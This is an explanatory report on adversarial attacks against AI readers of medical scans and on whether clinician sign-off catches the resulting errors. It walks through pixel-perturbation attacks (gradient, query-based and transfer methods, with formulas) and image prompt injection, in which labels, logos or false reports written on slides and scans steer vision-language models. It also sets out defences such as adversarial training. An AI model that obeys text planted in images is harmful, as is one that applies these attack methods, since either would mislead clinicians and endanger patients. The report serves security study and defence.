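# Adversarial attacks on automated medical image reading, and whether clinician approval catches the errors

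## How an automated scan read reaches a clinician's signature

Adversarial attacks on automated medical image reading are deliberate attempts to make software misread a scan. The newest scan-reading software is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a chest X-ray, a VLM can name a finding or write a whole radiology report. An attacker might change the pixels too slightly for anyone to see, place text inside the image for the model to read, or forge signs of disease in the scan. The usual protection against a wrong read, whatever caused it, is sign-off, in which a clinician approves the read and takes responsibility for it. How much sign-off protects a patient depends partly on what the clinician has on the screen when approving the read, which in turn depends on the route the image took to get there.

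Radiology has far more authorized AI products than other medical specialties. In GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), Golshani and Joseph counted 1,094 radiology entries among the 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed up to December 2025. Authorization lets a company sell a device but doesn't show that any hospital uses it. Golshani attributes the lead to radiology already having digital images, common file standards and systems that carry scans to the reader. Those systems would also carry an altered image.

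### From the scanner to the signature

*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides radiology's work into nine stages, from the doctor's order to the follow-up. Four of them matter here: taking the image, placing it on a radiologist's worklist, interpreting it, and writing the report.

A radiographer takes the X-ray, and the machine saves it as a DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) file, the standard format for medical images. The file contains the pixels, usually in thousands of shades of grey, and a header with the patient's name, the date, the equipment and the view. An ordinary photograph has 256 levels per colour, so a phone photograph or screenshot of the X-ray loses most of the shades, along with the header.

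The file then goes to the hospital's PACS, or picture archiving and communication system, which stores images and sends them to the workstations where doctors read them. US device rules, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2050*, describe image management software as a means for a trained practitioner to interpret the image. For automated reading, the image also goes to analysis software. In one mammography product, whose FDA summary Innolitics also hosts, forwarding software inside the hospital sends each image over a secure channel to a cloud service. The service analyses the image and returns a small DICOM result file for the PACS, in 3.35 minutes on average.

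If the product drafts reports, it returns a draft with the X-ray. The radiologist reviews both, makes any necessary changes to the draft, and signs it. The emergency doctor then treats the patient based on the signed report. Kwon Min-ji, a lawyer quoted in Bizhankook's *Beyond Interpretation to Judgment… The Era of AI Healthcare 2.0*, says that under current South Korean law, the approving doctor is responsible for a misdiagnosis even if software generated the findings. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) write in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, that liability may also extend to the developer and to the hospital that installed the system.

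### How the model turns a picture into sentences

A VLM works in three steps. First, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers. Many encoders shrink the image and cut it into small squares. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel squares gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. The encoder converts each square into a long list of numbers, then mixes information between the squares, so the list for a square at the edge of a lung also reflects the ribs and heart around it.

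The second step joins the image to text. A further layer converts the encoder's lists into the form that the language part of the model uses for words. The model can then process image and text as one sequence, for example the picture followed by the patient's age, the reason for the scan and an instruction to describe the findings. The encoder processes any letters in the picture along with the lungs, so an attacker can insert instructions to the model in the image.

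Third, the model generates words one at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole report is the product of those steps:

P(report | image, prompt) = P(w₁ | image, prompt) × P(w₂ | w₁, image, prompt) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁, image, prompt)

Here w₁ is the first word and w_T the last. Suppose the model is describing the right lung and gives "clear" a probability of 0.52 and "pneumothorax" (air leaked between the lung and the chest wall) 0.48. If it always picks the more likely word, it reports a clear lung. A change in the pixels that moves 0.03 of probability from "clear" to "pneumothorax" reverses the finding. Every later word depends on the earlier ones, so the closing summary will probably repeat the error in prose as fluent as a correct report's.

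### Four uses of the output

Hospitals can show the software's marks beside the image, use its output for triage, give the clinician a draft to edit, or let the software's read stand without a clinician. Marks and triage are in clinical use in 2026, and drafting has begun in a few places. Reading without a clinician has a US payment code for retinal disease, but its status for chest X-rays is less clear. Regulators' documents establish what companies may sell, but most of the evidence about what hospitals actually use comes from company announcements, and companies have a reason to exaggerate the pace of adoption.

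Marks are the oldest of the four. FDA guidance defines computer-assisted detection as software that identifies, marks or highlights parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. The marks can appear while the doctor reads, which FDA (2020) discusses in its order on medical image analyzers, or only after the doctor has looked unaided. Imaging Technology News' *Qure.ai's qXR-Detect nets six new indications cleared by the FDA* (2026) describes a chest X-ray product that draws boxes around suspicious regions. The underlying technology is changing even where the display looks the same. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) covers detection software that runs on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

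Coreline Soft (2026) says St. Joseph's Health in Paterson, New Jersey, shows its lung-screening results inside the hospital's existing PACS. In *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), Qure.ai says its platform is used at more than 250 US sites. Coreline Soft (2026), which sells AI software for lung screening, also says Germany's national lung-screening programme pays only when AI-supported analysis accompanies both the first and the second read.

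Triage software changes the order of the queue. The FDA created the category in 2018 for Viz.ai's ContaCT. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), such a device alerts clinicians to an urgent scan but may not mark the image or remove any case from the queue. The standard of care remains the default for every patient. The FDA's *Product Classification* for software that prioritizes lesions adds that the software's image analysis may be used only for triage and notification.

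Because of these limits, a doctor still reads a scan that the software wrongly passes over, though perhaps too late. The FDA also lists the risk that a positive alert for one patient can delay the reading of other patients' scans. An attacker who could produce false alerts might therefore harm patients whose images the attacker had not altered.

Software that drafts findings does much more of the work than earlier software that only highlights spots. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, contrasts highlighting a spot for a radiologist to write up with processing the whole image and drafting many of the findings. The regulatory categories come from the earlier software. A manufacturer's October 2025 petition, summarised by the American College of Radiology (ACR), covers FDA device types for detection, diagnosis, the two combined, and triage,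 but none for drafting.

South Korea and the European Union have both approved report-drafting software. *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026), published in June, reports that the Korean regulator approved M4CXR, which writes preliminary chest X-ray reports, as a Class 3 device. Bizhankook dates the approval to April and reports a first supply contract, with Pusan National University Hospital. In Europe, a2z Radiology AI announced in November 2026 that its CT software, which detects 182 findings and supports report drafting, had obtained a Class IIb certificate. The company says a physician independently reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis. The software is not sold in the United States, where it has no FDA clearance.

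In the United States, developers of drafting software have mostly announced "breakthrough" designations, which speed up the FDA's review but do not permit them to sell the software. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) covered Cognita's designation in March, reportedly the first for a generative model in radiology. Aidoc announced its designation in June (Aidoc, 2026), and Harrison.ai announced one in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

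Some American radiologists already work with AI drafts. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Cognita's parent company, states in *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* that doctors in one US practice review, edit and sign reports to which its investigational vision-language models contribute, under a research protocol. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a study at Northwestern University in Chicago that put a drafting model into live practice. Documentation became 15.5% more efficient, and the researchers saw no loss of clinical accuracy.

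The drafts' error rate is harder to establish. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Stanford thoracic radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong estimates from published studies that 15 to 20% of generated reports contain hallucinations or unsupported statements, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never took place. In her own comparison of four models, the rate ranged from 5% to 55%. Bizhankook reports a rate below 0.2% for M4CXR but doesn't explain how it was measured, so it can't be compared with Hong's figures.

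In the remaining case, no clinician is involved in the read. Bizhankook reports that the US Medicare agency has a billing code, CPT 92229, for software that detects retinal disease autonomously, and values the physician's work at zero. Radiologists are divided on whether software is ready to read chest X-rays alone. After a debate at RSNA's 2025 meeting, 68.4% of respondents to an informal poll agreed with the radiologist Warren Gefter that current models are not accurate or reliable enough to do so. The other 31.6% sided with Saurabh Jha, who argued that the task no longer needs a medical degree. The poll was about readiness, so we can't learn from it whether any clinic already lets software report chest X-rays alone.

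### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 people have a chest X-ray and 20 of them have a pneumothorax. Software reads all 100 images, then reads them again after an attacker has altered every one. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disease present, software reports it (true positive) | 16 | 4 |
| Disease present, software misses it (false negative) | 4 | 16 |
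| Disease absent, software reports it (false positive) | 8 | 18 |
| Disease absent, software reports none (true negative) | 72 | 62 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software labels diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels healthy. Before the attack, the software in this example has a sensitivity of 80% (16 of 20) and a specificity of 90% (72 of 80). Real products make both kinds of error even without an attack. AuntMinnie's *AZmed secures two FDA clearances for its AI chest x-ray software* reports the manufacturer's figures for AZchest on lung nodules, a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 82.9%. At those rates, the software misses 11 or 12 of every 100 patients who have a nodule and flags about 17 of every 100 who have none.

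The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack makes wrong. The software began with 88 correct answers (16 + 72). If its 12 original mistakes stay mistakes, the attack makes 12 correct answers about diseased patients and 10 about healthy ones wrong, so its success rate is 22 of 88, or 25%.

Sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 20%, which is worse than that figure suggests. The success rate also depends on the denominator. Counting only the diseased patients would give 12 of 16, or 75%, and counting every wrong answer after the attack, including old mistakes, would give 34%. All three figures describe the same attack on the same images, so readers need to know which cases a success rate includes to interpret it.

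A draft report makes many claims at once, and strictly each finding needs its own table. Company figures may also measure something other than sensitivity. Mosaic reports that, in an analysis of 237,905 past exams, its models added about 40% more expert-confirmed findings on average. Its expert panels reviewed only cases in which the AI draft, the original report or both had flagged something. They would not have seen a disease that both had missed, so the 40% is not a sensitivity and can't be converted into one.

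### Where an image could change, and who would gain

Someone might alter the X-ray at any of four points along its route. An outside provider may have taken the image, in which case the receiving hospital has no original to compare it with. The image may travel between institutions on a disc or memory stick, or by upload. It is then stored in the archive, where some staff and software have permission to change files. Finally, the hospital may send a copy to the company that runs the model.

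An image altered on the last of these links reaches only the model, and the radiologist still sees the archive's untouched image. An alteration made earlier reaches both. This matters most for a forgery, because a radiologist who looks carefully at a forged tumour is looking at the same false evidence that the software received. If the change is too small to see, the radiologist has in effect a good image in either case, but may rely on the draft instead. Brady and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's decision over a human one, particularly when a radiologist is tired.

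Possible motives can only be inferred from who would benefit. An invented finding could support an insurance or disability claim, justify a paid follow-up procedure, or move a patient up the queue. A hidden finding could harm a particular person, or help someone pass a medical examination for a job or life insurance. In a drug trial that judges success by scans, either kind of error could be worth a great deal of money. Almost any error would serve someone who might want to extort a hospital or discredit a competitor's product. Sign-off offers no protection when the person who signs is also the one who profits.

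We did not search device incident reports, security disclosures or court records, so we don't know whether anyone has ever attacked an automated read in a working hospital. Even a thorough search could miss cases, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary software error. If Hong's estimate is roughly right, ordinary errors appear in at least one draft in seven. A radiologist who notices one will correct the report and move on to the next patient, with little reason to ask whether somebody had changed the file.

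## Pixel changes too small to see

An attacker who wants a wrong read to look like an ordinary software error has good reason to leave no visible mark on the scan. In 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* that attackers could deceive medical classifiers, programs that give each image one label from a fixed list. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites that warning in its list of possible harms: misdiagnosis, insurance fraud and a loss of confidence in medical AI. The newer experiments mostly target models that write text. All the experiments in this section took place in laboratories on research image collections.

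### How an attacker computes the change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong output. A model's loss is a number that is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability and large when it doesn't. A common loss is −ln P(correct answer), which is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 at a probability of 0.1. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

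Write x for the image, y for the correct answer, f for the model, L for the loss and δ (delta) for the change. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the most that any one pixel may change, and the attacker may change every pixel in the image by up to that amount. A budget of 4/255 is 1.6% of the range from black to white, and 16/255 is 6.3%.

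To solve the problem, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓL. It contains one number per pixel, which gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, ignores the size of those numbers and keeps only their signs:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

In a single step, the attack brightens each pixel by ε if brightening it would raise the loss, and darkens it by ε if darkening it would.

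In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so directions that were right at the start may be wrong by the end of a large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)))

If a step takes a pixel more than ε from its original brightness, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. With steps of 1/255 and a budget of 16/255, a pixel can reach its limit in 16 steps. Later steps can't increase the largest change, but they can improve the pattern of changes.

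### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier looks at only four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and computes:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄

Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightnesses of four pixels by weights of 2, −1, 1 and −2, adds the results, and reports disease if the score is above zero. One patient's pixels have brightnesses of 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.55, so the score is 1.00 − 0.40 + 0.60 − 1.10 = 0.10, and the classifier correctly reports disease. An attacker who can change each brightness by 0.02 lowers the score by darkening the two pixels with positive weights and brightening the two with negative weights. The brightnesses are now 0.48, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.57, so the score is 0.96 − 0.42 + 0.58 − 1.14 = −0.02, and the classifier reports that the patient is healthy.

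That worked on four pixels because the patient was close to the borderline. The largest possible change in a linear score is ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), where the w's are the weights. This sum grows with the number of pixels, and a real image has far more pixels, so the attacker doesn't need a borderline patient.

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. In a simple example, each pixel has a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and the patient's score is 2.0, well on the disease side. If each pixel can change by at most 4/255, changing one moves the score by at most about 0.00016. Changing all of them in the worst direction lowers it by 7.9, to −5.9.

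Random noise of the same size barely affects this classifier. If each pixel's value rises or falls by 4/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only 0.035. The attacker's pattern changes the score 224 times as much without changing any pixel by more than 4/255.

Real networks aren't linear, but they may behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in much the same way, an explanation that Dong and colleagues trace to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. A second, compatible explanation, from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, is that models learn patterns that help predict the right label in the training images but are so faint that a tiny change can disrupt them.

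Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, ran the one-step attack on a small classifier that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They trained it on 600 images and tested it on 150. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.021 of the brightness range, or about 5 of the 255 levels, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% (95% confidence interval roughly 54% to 70%). The classifier recognised all 50 COVID-19 cases before the attack and 36 of them afterwards.

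An attacker chooses the direction of each pixel's change to hurt the model, so the effects add up, as in the toy classifier. The pixel changes from JPEG compression aren't aimed at the model, so their effects should largely cancel. Gabriel and Yusuf note that compression and scanner calibration alter pixels by about as much as an attack does, but that isn't enough to infer, as they do, that clinical systems may already be in danger during routine use. Routine changes may still cause errors, but we can't work out how many from the size of an adversarial change.

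### From a label to a report

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so an attacker only needs to make a wrong label score higher than the right one. A model that writes text can go wrong in many more ways, but most of them are useless to an attacker. A draft full of nonsense, for example, would alert the radiologist immediately. The attacker needs a fluent report with one finding missing, invented or moved to the other lung.

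The mathematics barely changes for a whole report. Its loss is −ln P(report | image, prompt), the sum of the losses for its words.

An attacker who only wants to make the correct report unlikely raises this loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular false report, so they put that report's words into the formula and lower the loss instead.

Running the calculation through the whole model at every step takes a lot of computation, so many attacks target only the image encoder. They search for a small δ that makes the encoder's output for the altered image as different as possible from its output for the original, or as similar as possible to its output for some other picture. The language part then bases its text on a false description of the scan.

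The text prompt makes an attack harder, because someone who alters a file in a hospital archive may not know what question the software will have to answer about it. *SPARTA* (Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to work across many questions. They optimised the image change against a text context that was adjusted to counter the attack, and they altered the image's frequencies (its coarse and fine patterns) rather than individual pixels. Across three medical VLMs and four question-answering datasets, the average attack success rate was 67%, against 62% for the method they compared it with. The gain is modest, but even the older method changed most answers.

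Measuring success is also harder with reports. A program can count how often the answer to a multiple-choice question changed from right to wrong, but someone has to judge whether a new paragraph of findings is dangerously different or just worded differently. Researchers often use another language model to make that judgment, as in the largest experiment described below.

### What the attacker has to know

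The gradient formulas assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute ∇ₓL directly. This is realistic for open models, whose weights anyone can download. A hospital vendor normally keeps its weights private, but attackers have two ways around this.

One method is to estimate the model's gradient from its outputs. The attacker repeatedly changes the image slightly, submits it, and checks whether the probability of the correct answer rose or fell. Testing 50,176 pixels one at a time would take more than 50,000 queries per estimate, so practical methods test broad, smooth patterns, which take far fewer numbers to describe.

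*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) reports an attack of this kind on two medical models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, and on the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B. The attack used each model's scores for possible next words. With a fixed limit on the size of the pixel changes, it made more than 40% of initially correct answers wrong on multiple-choice questions from the MedXpertQA benchmark. The images included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms. The attack worked better when it could change colours as well as brightness.

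That rate counts only answers that were right before the attack, so the models' ordinary mistakes don't inflate it. It still needs to be compared with the effect of random noise of the same size, because a VLM's multiple-choice answers can also change when someone merely rewords the question or reorders the options. The attack also requires access to the next-word scores. A product that returns only a finished report gives an attacker much less information, so vendors can protect against the attack fairly easily by keeping those scores private and watching for long runs of nearly identical images.

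The other option for an attacker without access to the target model's weights is a transfer attack. The attacker computes the change on a substitute model, without querying the target, and hopes that it also works on the target. This often works when both models use the same or a similar image encoder. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, studied what happens when the models differ. In that case, the change must mislead an encoder it wasn't designed for, and its effect must persist through the rest of the target model and alter the text.

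Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose models rely on quite different parts of the same picture. They took the 20% of image patches most important to each of two models, and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.112 for LLaVA, a VLM that anyone can download, and one version of the encoder CLIP. Two random selections of that size would give about 0.11. An attacker who targets the patches most important to CLIP therefore hits LLaVA's most important patches about as often as by chance.

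### MedFocusLeak

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested their medical transfer attack, MedFocusLeak, which computes its changes on four versions of CLIP. They applied it to six VLMs: the commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open general models InternVL and QwenVL, and the medical models BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer their makers' newest models. The researchers collected 1,000 images with known findings, including chest X-rays, CT, MRI, mammograms, ultrasound and photographs of skin.

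For each image, GPT-4 wrote a false but plausible finding by changing a few words of the true one, such as "mild" to "moderate" or "left" to "right". A second program outlined the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis and selected ten patches of background. The attack then altered only those patches, in 300 steps with a budget of 16/255, so that the substitute encoders would represent them with numbers similar to those for the false finding. An extra term in the loss shifted the model's attention from the diagnostic region to the altered patches.

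Leaving the diagnostic region alone helps the attacker, since a doctor who checks the tumour sees the real tumour. But Zhang and colleagues found that changes to the background transfer poorly between models, because the target model often doesn't use the background. MedFocusLeak's results are consistent with this. Without the extra attention term, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.55 on QwenVL and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini.

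Those scores are ratings from 0 to 1, not success rates. GPT-4 compared the attacked model's text before and after the attack and rated how well the attack had changed a diagnostic detail while keeping the same type of scan. Its instructions defined 0.4 to 0.6 as a partial or ambiguous attack and 0.7 or more as a successful one. The average was 0.79 for InternVL, 0.75 for QwenVL and 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision. Averages for the different image types ranged from 0.45 to 0.51 for GPT-5 and from 0.43 to 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

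An average of 0.5 could mean that half the attacks succeeded completely and half failed, or that nearly all produced a doubtful change. The risks to patients would be very different in each case. Some of the individual errors were serious. In one example, the attack changed a brain MRI report from mentioning a possible tumour to describing a normal scan. In another, it changed a possible pigmented skin lesion to a suspected malignant melanoma.

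The scores may be unreliable for several reasons. GPT-4 both wrote the false findings and judged the results. It compared each altered output with the model's earlier output, not with the true diagnosis, so a change from a wrong answer to a right one could also count in the attack's favour. VLMs can describe the same image differently on different runs, and the paper's tables don't give a score for two descriptions of the same unaltered image. The ultrasound results for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision are labelled "predicted" without explanation.

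The comparison with earlier attacks is also less clear than the paper's text suggests. Ghosh and colleagues combine GPT-4's score with a measure of image similarity. They write that their result of 0.408 on GPT-5 nearly doubles the best rival's 0.225, but their table lists a rival at 0.330, which would make the improvement about a quarter.

A smaller test avoids the judging problem. The researchers asked the models to choose a diagnostic category for each of 100 chest X-rays and counted any wrong choice as a success for the attack. The success rate exceeded 90% on BioMedLlama-Vision. This count includes any images the model would have misread without the attack, so the attack caused a smaller, unknown share of the errors.

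Simple defences, such as adding random noise to the altered images or passing them through a program that removes perturbations, helped by lowering the score to about 0.51 on QwenVL and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. In Gabriel and Yusuf's tests, however, blurring reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.3% to 34.7%. Disease often occupies only a few pixels, as Dong and colleagues note, so cleaning an image can remove the evidence of disease along with the attack.

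Together, the results make it likely that changes computed on freely available encoders can alter what commercial models write about scans. They don't show how often a hospital would receive a dangerously wrong report.

### Removing or inventing a nodule in a CT report

Experiments on chest CT are closer to the report-drafting products now entering hospitals. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) attacked two models that generate full reports from three-dimensional chest scans, using the public RadGenome dataset. They first defined which changes to a report would be clinically dangerous, then designed a targeted attack to produce them. The attack made the models omit high-risk findings, such as nodules or lesions, and report findings that weren't there. An omission could delay a cancer diagnosis, and a false finding could send a healthy patient for a biopsy.

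This matches the real danger better than a flipped multiple-choice answer does, because the output is the kind of document a radiologist would receive. But Irshad and colleagues changed the text prompt as well as the scan. In a hospital, the prompt probably comes from the vendor's software and the doctor's order, so someone who can alter an image file may be unable to alter the prompt. The result applies most directly to an attacker who controls both the scan and the prompt, such as an insider with access to the connection between the hospital and the model.

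### Invisible to whom?

Papers on these attacks often call the changes imperceptible, but the evidence for that varies widely. Sometimes the only evidence is the attack's budget, which is the most that any pixel is allowed to change. A budget of 16/255 means no pixel changes by more than 6.3% of the brightness range, but whether a person can see the result depends on the image. A faint pattern that disappears into the texture of a skin photograph could be easy to see against the smooth black background of an X-ray.

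Gabriel and Yusuf relied on their own inspection of example images. The query-based study claims only that its changes remain clinically plausible and resemble the traces of ordinary image processing, so a change might be visible without arousing suspicion.

Ghosh and colleagues ran the original and altered images through a medical image encoder, compared the resulting numbers, and reported a similarity score of 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect match. This score is weak evidence about what a person would notice, because adversarial attacks work by exploiting the fact that an encoder can give very different numbers to images that look the same to a person.

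Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, also rated 30 cases per image type for each of three attacks. On the five-point scale for image quality, 5 meant indistinguishable from the original and 3 meant noticeable changes in an image that was still interpretable. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.5, and two earlier attacks averaged 3.1 and 1.5. MedFocusLeak was the least conspicuous of the three, but its score is closer to "noticeable" than to "indistinguishable" and doesn't support the paper's claim that the attack is stealthy enough to deceive human experts.

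The interns may have had an easier task than a working doctor. They rated the altered image against the original, whereas a radiologist who receives an altered scan has nothing to compare it with and isn't looking for tampering. But the paper doesn't describe any blinding, so the interns' ratings may reflect what they knew about the attacks. A better test would mix altered and untouched scans, have clinicians read them as usual without telling them about the attack, and only afterwards ask them to pick out the altered ones. If they did no better than chance, it would be justified to call the changes "imperceptible" for those images and readers.

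Whether a radiologist could see the change would depend on the display. Radiologists often narrow the range of greys shown to bring out a particular tissue. If the display covers only a quarter of the original range, a change of 6.3% of the original range becomes about 25% of the displayed range. A pattern that is invisible in a figure on a web page could therefore be obvious at a radiologist's workstation.

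An attacker can use a smaller pixel-change budget, but this makes the attack less effective. Cutting the budget from 16/255 to 4/255 lowered MedFocusLeak's score from 0.74 to 0.43 on QwenVL and from 0.48 to 0.33 on Gemini. Visibility hardly matters if the attacker alters only the copy that goes to the model.

### Training a model on attacked images

The best-known defence is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model while they train it, then teach it to give the right answer on the altered images. Formally, they choose the model's weights θ to solve:

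minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner part is the attacker's problem from before, which PGD solves approximately. The outer part is ordinary training on the worst images PGD finds. Since the model changes after every round, developers have to compute new attacks throughout training.

Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, applied this to Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, using about 89,000 medical image questions covering eight types of image. They trained it in two stages. In the first, the model learned to reproduce correct answers despite the attack. In the second, it produced several answers to each altered image, a separate model scored the quality of the written reasoning, and training made the model more likely to give the better-scoring answers. One version of the model gives only an answer, and the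 other writes out its reasoning first.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Original images | Images under PGD attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no medical fine-tuning | 78.00 | 59.50 |
| MedGemma-4B, no further fine-tuning | 68.75 | 54.38 |
| Standard fine-tuning, answer only | 95.43 | 26.07 |
| Standard fine-tuning, with reasoning | 94.25 | 25.14 |
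| Adversarial training, answer only | 92.77 | 82.27 |
| Adversarial training, with reasoning | 91.47 | 84.45 |

Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on unaltered images by about 17 points but made the model much more vulnerable to attack. A hospital that compared products only on unaltered images would have chosen the model that failed worst under attack. The model probably became more vulnerable because fine-tuning taught it faint patterns specific to these datasets, which are useful only until an attacker alters them, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

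Adversarial training kept most of the gain. It lowered accuracy on original images by about three points and raised accuracy under attack from about 25% to 84%. It also took a third more computing time, 192 hours instead of 144 for each type of image, on 16 high-end processors. The version that writes out its reasoning scored two points higher under attack than the version that doesn't, which is too small a difference to show that reasoning protects models in general.

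The meaning of the 84% depends on how strong the attack was. During training, Pramana and colleagues used five PGD steps and a limit of 0.01, whereas MedFocusLeak uses 300 steps. They describe the attack as changing the image, but in their list of settings it changes the input embeddings, the numbers into which the model converts its inputs. A limit of 0.01 on those numbers can't be compared with a limit on pixels. They don't state a separate limit for the attack they used in testing.

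Pramana and colleagues also tested the defence only against PGD, the attack the model had learned to resist. They acknowledge that they left out other optimisation methods, changes to the text, and adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs to defeat a known defence. Omitting adaptive attacks matters most, because a defence can make the gradient uninformative and so stop PGD from finding harmful changes that a different method could still find within the budget. An attacker might also target the written reasoning so that it leads to a wrong answer.

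SafeMed-R1 includes a second defence, randomised smoothing, that is meant to hold against any attack up to a certain size. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image, asks the model about each one, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under noise of strength σ, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and R measures the size of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Pramana and colleagues describe the method but report no values of R, and write that the calculation remains expensive for large VLMs.

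In an invented example with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, R is 0.32. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale image by 4/255, the size of the whole change is 224 × 0.0157, or 3.5. That is about eleven times R, so the guarantee does not apply.

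## Text placed inside the image

An attacker can also mislead a VLM by writing words on the scan, which requires no computation. In this attack, called image prompt injection, the model reads the added text as an instruction or as evidence. Anyone who can edit an image file can try it, because it requires neither the model's weights nor a substitute model. The attack experiments below all took place in laboratories, mostly on general-purpose models that aren't approved medical products.

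### Why words can outweigh the picture

A conventional program keeps its commands separate from the data it works on. A VLM processes the picture and prompt together, so it has no firm boundary between the vendor's instruction to describe the lungs and a sentence printed across them. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) looked for where words from an image enter the language processing of three model families by comparing each model's internal activity on original images and on copies with the text painted out. The location depended on how a model joins images to language. The Qwen models were most sensitive to the text about halfway through their layers.

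Training probably adds to the problem. Captions and labels in training images are usually right, so models can learn to predict the correct answer by copying them. A model may then copy a label even when the rest of the image contradicts it.

In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues put the logos of two invented hospitals, a national centre for ovarian cancer and one for prostate cancer, on 30 microscope slides of tumour tissue. They asked three models which of five cancers each slide showed. Without a logo, Claude 3 Opus was right 30% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43% and GPT-4o 18%. With the matching logo, accuracy rose to between 90% and 100%, and with the wrong one it fell to between 0% and 9%. The logos contained no instruction or diagnosis. A pathologist might also take the hospital's name as a clue, but would still look at the tissue.

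An inability to read the images doesn't explain the result. In another test by the same researchers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the mutation type of thyroid tumours on unmarked slides 93% of the time, but it was never right when the same slides carried a false handwritten label.

### Text that belongs on a scan

Software can't treat all text in a medical image as an attack, because much of it serves a purpose. X-rays carry a marker for the left or right side, and ultrasound machines print measurements and settings on the picture. Diagnostic text can also end up in an image by accident. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, mention screenshots of teaching cases and annotations that hospital systems add when they export an image.

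Pathologists write directly on their slides for teaching and documentation, and to mark cancer tissue for molecular tests, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Potential weakness of popular AI models*. Five German pathology departments each checked at least 100 recent cases for Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues. On average, 18.1% of the slides had pen marks, and two-thirds of those had readable text, or roughly one slide in eight overall. In a public research archive, the share of marked slides ranged from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. A pathologist who wrote the wrong tumour stage on a slide could unintentionally mislead a model.

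### Instructions, false reports and hidden text

An injected instruction is a command to the model, for example to leave out a finding. An injected false report looks like something a doctor or a machine might have written about the patient. Developers can train a model to disregard commands inside an image, but a false report contains no command. It's also less conspicuous. A radiologist who noticed a command to the software on a chest X-ray would know that something was wrong, but could mistake a line of false findings for a leftover annotation.

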